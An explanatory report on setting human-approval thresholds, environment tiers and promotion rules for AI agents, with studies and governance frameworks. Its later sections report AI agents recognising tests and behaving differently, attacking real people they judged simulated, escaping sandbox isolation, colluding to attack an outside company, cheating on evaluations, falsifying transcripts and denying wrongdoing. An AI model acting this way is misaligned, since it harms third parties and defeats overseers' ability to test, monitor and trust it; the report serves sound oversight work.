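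Stored preferences can reduce needless prompts. Given the same request to create a public link without a password, the guard asked first when the user required passwords on such links and acted when the user had approved that exact file in advance. On pairs of cases where a preference changed the right answer, the guard's accuracy was 88.4% without the preference and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. But when the researchers made the stored preferences contradictory or out of date in 100 cases, under-asking rose from 5.7% to 12.0%.

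### GuardedAct: asking according to simulated damage

Safety Sentry evaluates an action from its description and context. GuardedAct, a repair system for microservices like the shop's, first tries the action on a simulated copy of the system (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*). A language model proposes a ranked list of repairs from five permitted types. For each one, GuardedAct replays the last five minutes of measurements through lightweight stand-ins for the shop's programs, applies the repair, and simulates the next 60 seconds. This takes about eight seconds per repair.

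The simulation gives an estimate of damage, *B*. For every program within three links of the one under repair, the software multiplies two numbers and adds up the results:

*B* = sum of (traffic weight × share of the simulated time spent degraded)

The traffic weight ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how many requests the program handles. A program counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher.

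The software then combines the damage with *r*, a score for how easily someone can undo that type of repair:

confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B*max is the damage from the worst repair proposed in the same incident. The researchers used 30 past recoveries to set *r* at 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration, 0.45 for limiting the request rate, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining a program of its work and 0.10 for a restart. The repair runs automatically if the confidence reaches the threshold, normally 0.6, and otherwise goes to a person.

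Suppose the agent proposes restarting the shop's payment program. In the simulation, the restart degrades checkout (weight 0.8) half the time and the order program (weight 0.5) a fifth of the time. The damage is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the worst repair on the list would do damage of 1.0, the confidence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so an engineer has to decide.

#### Results

Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a test social network application running on 30 microservice instances, with 100 trials per kind of fault. Collateral damage is the share of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair.

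| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Collateral damage | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules for each fault | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model limited to the five repair types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct, threshold 0.6 | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Limiting the model to predefined repair types accounted for over half of the fall in collateral damage, as it did in Bindschaedler's tests. The simulation and the threshold together accounted for the rest, but they required sending one action in three to a person.

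The researchers also varied the threshold, one of the few published measurements of what this setting does:

| Threshold | Harm | Recovery | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | below 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.70 | below 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.9 | below 2% | 65% | 80% |

Raising the approval threshold reduces harm more, and recovery less, when the threshold is low. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.55 sends 23 more actions in every 100 to a person, lowers recovery by four points and reduces harm by at least eight points. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.9 sends another 30 in every 100 to a person and lowers recovery by 17 points, but reduces harm by less than four points. The researchers recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70.

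#### Weaknesses

The formula measures damage relative to the worst repair on the list, so a repair can look safer just because the model also proposed a more damaging one. If the worst candidate in the example did damage of 1.25 instead of 1.0, the confidence in restarting the payment program would rise from 0.55 to 0.64, and the same restart would go ahead without an engineer. When the model proposes only one repair, any damage it does counts as the maximum, and the confidence equals *r*. An otherwise harmless restart that briefly slowed a single program would then score 0.10.

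The confidence also can't fall below *r*, so restoring an earlier configuration scores at least 0.90 no matter how much of the shop it takes down. It passed automatically at every threshold in the sweep. The system labels each repair's damage low, medium or high by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but the decision formula doesn't use the label. An absolute limit, like Bindschaedler's cap on the number of programs a repair may affect, would close both gaps.

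Some of the published results are hard to reconcile. Removing the threshold check lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, which the researchers attribute to risky repairs that caused new failures. But in the threshold sweep, recovery rose as the threshold fell, reaching 94% at 0.3, where the check held back only 5% of actions. For both results to hold, releasing that last 5% would have to cut recovery by more than 20 points. Without the check, GuardedAct would also have recovered fewer incidents than the version with neither the check nor simulation. The harm rates at the default threshold also conflict, at 5.2% in the main comparison and below 4% in the sweep, unless the two define harm differently.

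Cai and colleagues don't explain how they scored incidents that went to a person, so the fall in recovery at high thresholds may partly reflect assumptions about how quickly and well people respond. They tested one application with five kinds of fault, and they acknowledge that the simulation depends on a complete map of how the programs connect. A repair aimed at the wrong program can also look safe in the simulation and run automatically. The trade-off's direction is believable, but a deployer shouldn't copy the numbers.

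### Is an agent's own uncertainty a usable signal?

The simplest trigger needs neither a guard model nor a simulation. The agent states how confident it is and asks when the figure is low, much as AutoResearchClaw's CoPilot mode could pause. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the threshold for a well-calibrated agent, which should ask when its confidence is below 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of asking and *L* is the cost of a mistake. This is the earlier rule with a perfect reviewer. If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the threshold is 75%. With the $10,000 loss and the $2 question, it is 99.98%, and no agent's stated confidence is accurate to 0.02 percentage points. For rare, expensive harm, the estimate has to come from other evidence, such as the type of action and the record of past incidents.

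Models have trouble even at ordinary levels of confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on real decisions that people had recorded, such as whether a loan was approved or a hotel booking cancelled. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Given the same information about how accurate they were likely to be, they also switched from asking to acting at very different levels of accuracy. GPT-5-mini was as likely to ask as to act at an accuracy of 53%, GPT-5-nano at 91%, and two others were still more likely to ask at 100%. Swapping one model for another, even within the same family, can therefore shift the effective threshold, as it can with model judges.

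Stating the costs helps if the model also reasons about them. With a cost ratio of four, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and asking 62.0% of the time. Telling it the ratio raised this to 63.9%, and letting it reason at length left it at 61.9%, but doing both raised it to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, doing both raised the rate from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training Qwen on worked examples brought it to 100%, even on a type of decision absent from the training. But the prompts in that test stated the likely accuracy. The training had taught the model to do the arithmetic but not to judge when it was likely to be wrong, so without a stated accuracy it made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

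Confidence seems to be even less informative over a long task than in these single decisions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared late, when an agent is often about to commit its changes. Deployers who check calibration should therefore do so separately for early and late steps.

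An agent may also need to ask even when its confidence is justified. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists eight situations in which an agent should hold back, some visible in the request and others only once work has begun. Some, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous target or contradictory instructions, might lower the agent's confidence. But the list also includes irreversible actions with serious consequences, for which the agent should seek explicit confirmation however clear the request is. A confidence threshold would miss these actions, so they need a fixed rule.

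#### Risk of failure and the value of stepping in

The benefit of asking depends on *p* × *d*, so even an agent with a perfect estimate of the risk, *p*, also needs to estimate *d*, which can differ greatly between two situations with the same *p*. If the shop's agent is about to restart the wrong program, an engineer can correct the mistake. But asking achieves nothing if the order history is already gone and there is no backup, even though the risk of failure is just as high.

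In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied an agent in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks carried out through text commands. They replayed each run to a chosen point and then tried every option from there: carrying on, handing over to an expert, and giving up. Where the estimated risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up in 48%, and the risk score did not show which was better. Calibration cut the error in the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions, because it changes the scores without changing how they rank the cases.

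The researchers then trained a controller on the outcomes of the different options instead of on failure alone. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when the agent handed off, the results were:

| When the agent handed over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| When the risk of failure was high | 48% | 37% |
| When the trained controller chose to | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

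Handing over less often, at better-chosen points, worked better than handing over more often or constantly. Collecting the training data takes about twice as much computing as letting each run finish, though in a related test a quarter of the extra runs gave 92% of the benefit. The method needs an environment that the deployer can reset, so it suits a sandbox better than a live shop. The gain was much smaller on the other three benchmarks. The agents were small models, and the helper was another model, not a person who might be busy or tired. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of the benefit came from better handovers and how much from giving up sooner.

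#### When several agents share one person

The downside of asking depends on what else the reviewer has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack one piece of information and share one person who can answer. An agent can search for the answer itself, ask, or work on other parts of its task.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and a search finds it 60% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 17% after one failure and 8% after two, so at some point asking becomes a better choice than searching again. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if a search succeeds first.

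Wang and colleagues prove that a rule that decides when to ask by looking at each agent separately cannot always be optimal, because a question one agent could have answered itself may delay another that only the person can answer. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced the combined penalty for delay, searching and interruption by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, however many questions have come before.

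## Sandbox, testbed and production: changing the settings with the stakes

The break-even point for asking depends on how much harm a mistake can do in the environment where the agent is working. Suppose a mistake in a copy of the online shop costs $10, the price of resetting the copy. If a question costs $2, even a perfect reviewer is worth consulting only when the chance of a mistake exceeds 20%. In the live shop, where a mistake costs $10,000 as in the earlier example, the threshold is 0.02%. Settings that suit one environment can therefore be far too tight or too loose for another.

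### The three environments

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's actions should have no outside effect. A testbed is a realistic copy of the real system, or a limited part of it, that the deployer uses for trials. Production is the live system, where actions affect real users, data or equipment.

Deployers should choose settings based on what an agent's actions can affect, because the names of environments vary and can mislead. Many software teams speak of development, staging and production. In OpenAI's Codex, "sandbox" means a boundary that stays in place during real work, not a stage of testing. A testbed that serves 1% of the shop's customers is production for those customers. If a copy of the shop can still send email, it isn't a sandbox.

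For the shop's repair agent, the settings might look like this:

| | Sandbox | Testbed | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an action can affect | A disposable copy with invented orders | A full copy of the shop that receives copied traffic | Real customers, orders and payments |
| Outside connections | None | Stand-ins for the payment provider and mail service | Only those the repairs need |
| Quality threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
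| Attempts | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Restarting a program | Automatic | Automatic, with a limit on programs affected | Automatic, with a limit on programs affected |
| Changing order data | Automatic | Automatic, with review afterwards | Needs approval |
| Deleting data | Automatic | Needs approval | Forbidden |

The production column is the original configuration plus a limit on restarts. The sandbox allows more attempts because a failed repair there wastes only computing time. But the number of attempts also affects how many bad results pass the check, so a success rate measured with ten attempts doesn't predict the rate with three. Before release, the deployer should run the testbed with exactly the production settings.

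Approvals also make the trial's results harder to interpret. If an engineer refuses a few bad repairs in the testbed and the rest go well, the clean record is partly due to the engineer. A deployer who wants to know whether the agent can work without approval has to count every refused repair as a failure.

### A scheme for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes settings for agents that manage systems on Kubernetes, the platform for running microservices. The design, from October 2026, sorts actions into four kinds:

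| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and measurements | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and applies it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

This is stricter than the shop's settings in two ways. Deletion needs approval even in development. Restarts in production also need approval, while the shop's agent restarts programs by itself. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent responds to checkout errors by proposing a restart and waits for the on-call engineer to approve it. The approval covers only that action and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. Waiting guards against a restart that makes matters worse, but it lengthens the outage by however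 long the engineer takes to answer.

The sample rules in the paper don't fully match the table. They permit restarts, with approval, only in areas whose names begin with "prod-". No rule covers restarts elsewhere, so the software would refuse them in development, where the table makes them automatic. Another sample rule refuses deletions by agents, with no exception for development. The paper presents the rules as illustrations, and both errors make them stricter than the table. An error that made them looser would be worse. For example, if a deployer wrote a rule that allowed restarts wherever the name did not begin with "prod-", a live system called "payments" would get the development settings. Deployers can guard against such mistakes by testing each kind of action in each environment and by applying production settings to any environment the software doesn't recognise.

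Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and leaves the experiments to future work.

### Profiles for robots

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes four environment profiles for robots. The profiles differ in what they permit and in how closely software monitors an action in progress.

| Profile | Main settings | Monitor's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Relaxed force limits, no approval | 0.3 |
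| Testing | Extra logging, trials of undoing actions | 0.5 |
| Real robot | Stricter limits on motion, a way to undo actions | 0.7 |
| Space shared with people | Approval for some actions, restricted zones, readier interruption | 0.9 |

The same request can have different results under different profiles. A robot might carry an object at full speed in simulation, but on a real robot the software would lower the speed, restrict the route and require a safety margin. The refinement limit changes as well. After a failed grasp, a simulated robot may try again on its own, but a real one handling something fragile may have to stop and wait for a person.

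In 1,000 trials, the monitor detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during an action. That figure mostly reflects an assumption built into the simulator, which used the monitor's sensitivity as the probability of detecting each violation. The four sensitivities average 0.6. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also ran every sensitivity from 0 to 1. As sensitivity rose, the share of violations after which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 79.6% to zero, while recovery from failures barely changed. On those results alone, a deployer would always choose the maximum sensitivity. Qin and colleagues give a reason to choose a lower one, which is that a more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms, but their results don't show how many.

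The monitor did worst when a person came close to the robot, detecting only 24.8% of cases. It responds to nearby people only under the profile for shared spaces, which applied to about a quarter of the trials. So this check doesn't protect someone who walks up to a robot where the deployer didn't expect people. The most important protections should not depend on the deployer correctly predicting what will happen in a place.

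All four profiles, including the one for real robots, ran in simulation. The trials therefore don't show how the same settings perform in different environments, a comparison that Qin and colleagues leave to future work. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) defines a group of tests for part of this question, whether rules that work in simulation remain valid in deployment, but its experiment ran only the benchmark's other five groups.

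### Promotion and demotion

Promotion moves an agent to an environment with higher stakes or loosens its settings where it already works. Demotion does the reverse. For the shop's agent, promotion might have five stages:

1. The agent completes a set number of repairs in the sandbox without a failure.
2. It does the same in the testbed under production settings, while engineers introduce faults.
3. In shadow operation, it receives live alerts and proposes repairs, but the harness carries out none of them. Engineers compare the proposals with what they did themselves.
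4. It repairs live faults for a small share of customers.
5. It repairs faults for everyone.

Shadow operation uses real incidents at no risk, but it mainly tests the agent's first step. The agent's next step after a restart should depend on what the restart changed, but in shadow operation the restart never happens. Disagreement with the engineers also isn't always a mistake, because two different repairs can both work.

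Releasing the agent to a few customers limits the damage only if the system keeps those customers separate from the rest. If everyone's orders are in one database, an agent that handles 5% of incidents can still corrupt every order. A small release is also slow to reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs in one repair in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 50 repairs.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out promotion rules for laboratories where AI systems plan experiments and robots perform them. It has six levels:

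| Level | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 0 | People are in full control, and the AI advises |
| 1 | A person approves each step |
| 2 | The AI acts while a person monitors it continuously |
| 3 | The AI works alone within strict limits, with a person on standby |
| 4 | The AI works alone for long periods, with periodic checks |
| 5 | The AI works without people |

The limits at level 3 cover factors such as temperature, pressure, which chemicals may be combined and where a robot arm may move. *Safe-SDL* treats level 5 as not achievable with current systems.

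A system moves from level 2 to level 3 only after it has run without incidents, typically for several hundred operations. It drops to a lower level automatically after a safety incident or a broken constraint, and it can't rise again until people have found the root cause and verified the correction. Making demotion automatic and promotion slow is sensible, because an unnecessary demotion usually creates only some extra work. But that work arrives suddenly and goes to people who may have had little recent practice. The shop would need enough engineers on call to take over all the agent's repairs at once.

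Podala Narasimha's design includes a quicker demotion that applies to a single incident. The agent must hand over to a person after repeated failed repairs to the same object, after repeated refusals by the policy software, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that raised the alert. This would stop an agent that keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a database the program depends on. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, because they can happen without an attacker.

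Deployers also have to decide whether a blocked action counts as an incident. If the shop's agent proposes deleting the order history and the harness blocks it, the proposal should count against promotion even though it did no harm, because it shows what the agent would have done under looser settings.

### What a clean record proves

The calculation for labelled results under a quality threshold also works for clean runs. If runs are independent, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% chance of completing 300 without a failure. A deployer who sees 300 clean runs can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. After *n* clean runs, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/*n*.

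| Clean runs | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in 10,000 live runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

The true failure rate could be much lower than this upper bound, but a few hundred clean runs still provide weak assurance for a busy system. The "hundreds" of operations in *Safe-SDL* would put the bound between 1.5% (for 200 operations) and 0.3% (for 900). A laboratory might accept that risk if a failure would spoil a sample, but not if it could start a fire.

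The rule for counting runs also matters. Suppose a deployer requires 300 clean runs in a row and restarts the count after each failure. An agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually pass without improving, after about 1,900 runs on average. The deployer should either fix the number of runs in advance or include the failures in the calculation. With one failure, a 1% bound on the failure rate takes about 475 runs. Restarting the count does make sense after engineers correct the fault or change the agent's model, instructions or tools, because the earlier runs no longer describe the agent being tested.

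A large total can also include very little evidence about the most dangerous actions. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, 300 clean tool calls would include two or three irreversible ones, and three clean cases show only that the failure rate is below 63%. Deployers should therefore count each type of action separately. They will seldom collect enough clean cases of rare, irreversible actions to justify removing the approval requirement for them.

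### Why trial results may not carry over

The calculation also holds only if live cases resemble the trials. They may not, because the copy is incomplete. The stand-in for the shop's payment provider might always respond immediately, while the real provider sometimes charges a card and then loses the connection. A repair that repeats unanswered payment requests would pass every trial but sometimes charge customers twice in production. GuardedAct's simulated copy of a system has the same weakness if its map of the connections is incomplete.

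*Safe-SDL* proposes several precautions for simulated laboratories:

- The software compares the simulation's predictions with what the sensors record after each operation. If they keep diverging, either the simulation is wrong or a sensor is failing, and the laboratory may restrict operations until someone finds out which.
- Routine operations get a quick, simplified simulation. New materials and reactions that could run out of control get a detailed one.
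- The simulation covers the whole operation and not just its final state, since a mixture can overheat on the way to a safe temperature.

Simulated cases also tend to be more clear-cut than real ones. In the robot trials, the software wrongly refused none of 493 legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear division between what was allowed and what was not, and they expect false refusals in real use. The checks before each action took less than a millionth of a second in simulation, but passing messages between the parts of a real robot would typically add 100 to 500 millionths of a second per call. That delay is over a hundred times longer than the checks took in the trials, though still short enough for most robots.

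Tests can also miss rare faults. A fault that occurs in one live incident in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in 300 trials. Engineers can introduce rare faults deliberately, but then the overall failure rate no longer describes live use. Qin and colleagues, for example, made six kinds of violation equally common and note that real violations would not be evenly distributed. Separate failure rates for each kind of fault are more useful, because the deployer can weight them by how often each kind occurs in production.

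### Models that recognise tests

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an article on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's published test results for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic inspected the model's internal activity in transcripts from an automated audit. In 43% of them, it found evidence that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a significant choice. Among earlier models, the figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

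The main complaint in cheema's article is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in 43% of transcripts, the misbehaviour rate in the other 57% is 1.75%. If it recognises the test in 90%, the rate in the rest is 10%. Both rates would be higher still if the audit missed some cases of recognition.

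Awareness can also have the opposite effect, when a model wrongly treats real people as part of a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the evaluation, though no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

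According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers repeatedly corrected the model, telling it that its target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation, but it attacked just as often. Telling an agent in its instructions that a system is live is therefore a weak safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. So if the shop's agent wipes the order history in the testbed, the shop should not excuse it because it seemed to know the orders were invented.

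Closer monitoring in production could compensate for doubtful trials, but it may be getting less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. These findings come from pre-release tests of models, so they apply to the agents that deployers are about to adopt.

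Shadow operation avoids part of the problem because the alerts are real, although an agent might notice that its repairs have no effect. The first weeks of a small release give better evidence. If the agent's proposals in those weeks differ clearly from those it made in similar trials, the deployer should not rely on the trials.

### Does a sandbox justify full autonomy?

In a fully isolated sandbox, requiring human approval for each action prevents no harm and keeps the deployer from learning what the agent would do alone. This is a strong argument for full autonomy there, but it depends entirely on the isolation. An agent that escapes will be running with the loosest settings of any environment.

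METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an incident involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the evaluation was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

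At most a few percent of the agents launched were attackers, but there were so many agents that this was enough for a large attack. The calculation for clean runs assumes that agents act independently, but the attackers worked together and reached goals that none could have reached alone. Even a long clean record from agents working separately would not have ruled this out. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so a record used for promotion should come from logs that the agent can't alter.

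These numbers are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published account, but METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed, except where the text notes it.

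Many of the agents involved had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. In a smaller incident at AISI, an agent also faced a test it couldn't solve, because the test was misconfigured. It kept trying and attempted to reach AISI's own systems from outside the test environment. This set off an alarm, and no damage was done. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each and that all five cheated. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI regards its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases.

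Two incidents are too few to tell how often sandboxes fail, and both involved agents whose task was to break into systems. A repair agent has less reason to look for a way out. Still, the incidents suggest that a generous refinement limit is riskier in a sandbox than it seems, because an agent with an impossible task and no limit has time to try other things, including escape. The shop's agent should have to stop after ten attempts and report that it could not finish, and engineers should check that each trial can be solved.

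AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In one approach, described by Podala Narasimha, the sandbox holds no passwords or access keys, has no internet connection, and runs behind an extra layer of isolation from its host machine. The deployer discards it after each session and can cut off the agent's access everywhere with one rehearsed step. With those restrictions, the shop could let its agent delete anything inside the sandbox without asking. The production settings would still apply to any request to reach something outside it.

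## What laws and standards require, and who may change the settings

How much a setting protects depends on who may change it. An engineer trying to end an outage could remove `delete` from the list of forbidden actions in the shop's configuration. The agent would then be allowed to delete the order history, even if the shop had carefully tested the original settings.

### Who sets the limits

Four parties can limit an agent. The model developer trains the model and influences what it will refuse to do. The product maker builds the harness, so it decides which settings exist, what their defaults are and which ones customers can change. The deploying organisation, here the shop, picks the values and issues the agent's credentials. The individual user, such as the engineer on call, gives the agent tasks and answers its requests for approval. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI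 does with Codex.

A workable rule is that any party may tighten a setting but may loosen it only within the limits set by the parties ranked above it. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models ranks the code first, then the policies of the organisation that operates the model, then the user's instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, adds that users should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. For example, a shop assistant who can't open the payroll shouldn't be able to send an agent to read it.

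The parties at the top of this order know the least about any particular deployment. A model developer can't know whether a deletion in the shop would remove a temporary file or the order history. Developers' limits therefore suit actions that are wrong almost everywhere, such as hiding activity from auditors, and the deployer needs real authority over the rest. The shop might divide that authority like this:

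| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Require approval for restarts tonight | The engineer on call |
| Allow a fourth attempt in one incident | The engineer on call, with a log entry and automatic expiry |
| Lower the quality threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 | The agent's owner, after a colleague reviews the test results |
| Let the agent change live data without approval | The head of engineering and the security team together |
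| Remove `delete` from the forbidden list | The same two, and never during an incident |

The agent itself may make none of these changes.

### Locked defaults, change records and separation of duties

A locked default is a setting that users can't loosen, such as a deny rule in Claude Code's centrally managed settings. It protects against decisions that people make in a hurry and then forget. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a shell command, which is riskier, is permanent for that project or command. Tencent compensates with a monitor that requires fresh approval when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved that type.

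Someone will eventually have a legitimate need for an exception to a locked setting, and if official approval takes a week, people will look for a way around the lock. The shop needs a quick way to grant exceptions that expire automatically.

Change records can link an incident to the setting that allowed it. IMDA recommends matching the review to the size of the change. Small changes to a prompt get a light review, a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one, and a change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment. But the size of a change is hard to judge in advance. The rules file that cut Codex CLI's test score by almost a third in Dhuri's experiment would have counted as a small change to a prompt. Replacing the model that scores work against a quality threshold can also look minor, but it can move the effective threshold more than most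 deliberate adjustments do. Running the same set of tasks before and after every change is a safer way to judge its size.

Approvals need records too. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a forum the European Commission hosts, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may know that the override happened but not what the clinician saw or which version of the model produced the recommendation.

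Separation of duties means the person who wants a looser setting can't grant it alone. At PwC Singapore, a use case owner is responsible for how staff use a report-drafting agent, a risk team advises on controls, and a third team builds the agent and manages changes to its model. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, applies the idea to payroll. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, so neither a mistaken agent nor a planted instruction can raise that limit. Both examples come from IMDA's case studies, which don't measure whether the arrangements reduced harm.

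### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems, and it doesn't apply yet. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. Being an agent doesn't in itself make a system high-risk. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not the shop's repair agent.

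The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed most of them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the delay is meant to allow more time to write standards, tools and guidelines. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* marks no amendment to that article, so its requirements stay the same.

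Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
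- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve every action. An agent could in principle rank 500 applicants without asking anyone, provided the recruiter understands its weaknesses and can reject the ranking or stop the run. But stopping in a safe state takes more than ending the program, because an agent that halts halfway may have sent rejections to some applicants and not others.

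The duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks because it concerns awareness, and people who know about the problem may still over-rely on the system. In the experiments TecnoAndroid describes, even paying people for right answers barely reduced the effect of wrong AI hints. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports the objection that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always see how a model reached its result.

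The article is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate verification is essential because if each reviewer misses 30% of false matches, only 9% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but close to 30% do when the second reviewer usually follows the first. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

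### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance specifically for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. Regulators in France, Britain and Spain have also published on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

**Approval points.** IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own approval points, such as purchases above a certain amount. Approval requests should be short and state the risk clearly, and for a high-risk action the reviewer may have to write a justification. If no reviewer is reachable, the system should refuse the action.

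The framework also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they answer. A low rejection rate can mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent seldom makes mistakes. To find out which, a deployer could plant requests that a careful reviewer would refuse, as Anthropic did with its professional testers.

**Limits on actions.** IMDA prefers limits in software to instructions in a prompt, and advises giving agents only the tools and data they need. It doesn't prescribe a quality threshold or refinement limit, but one case study describes an agent with both. The agent, Cyber Sierra's, fills in security questionnaires, and a model judge and a set of automatic measures score each answer. If the answer hasn't passed both within three rounds of revision, the software ends the run.

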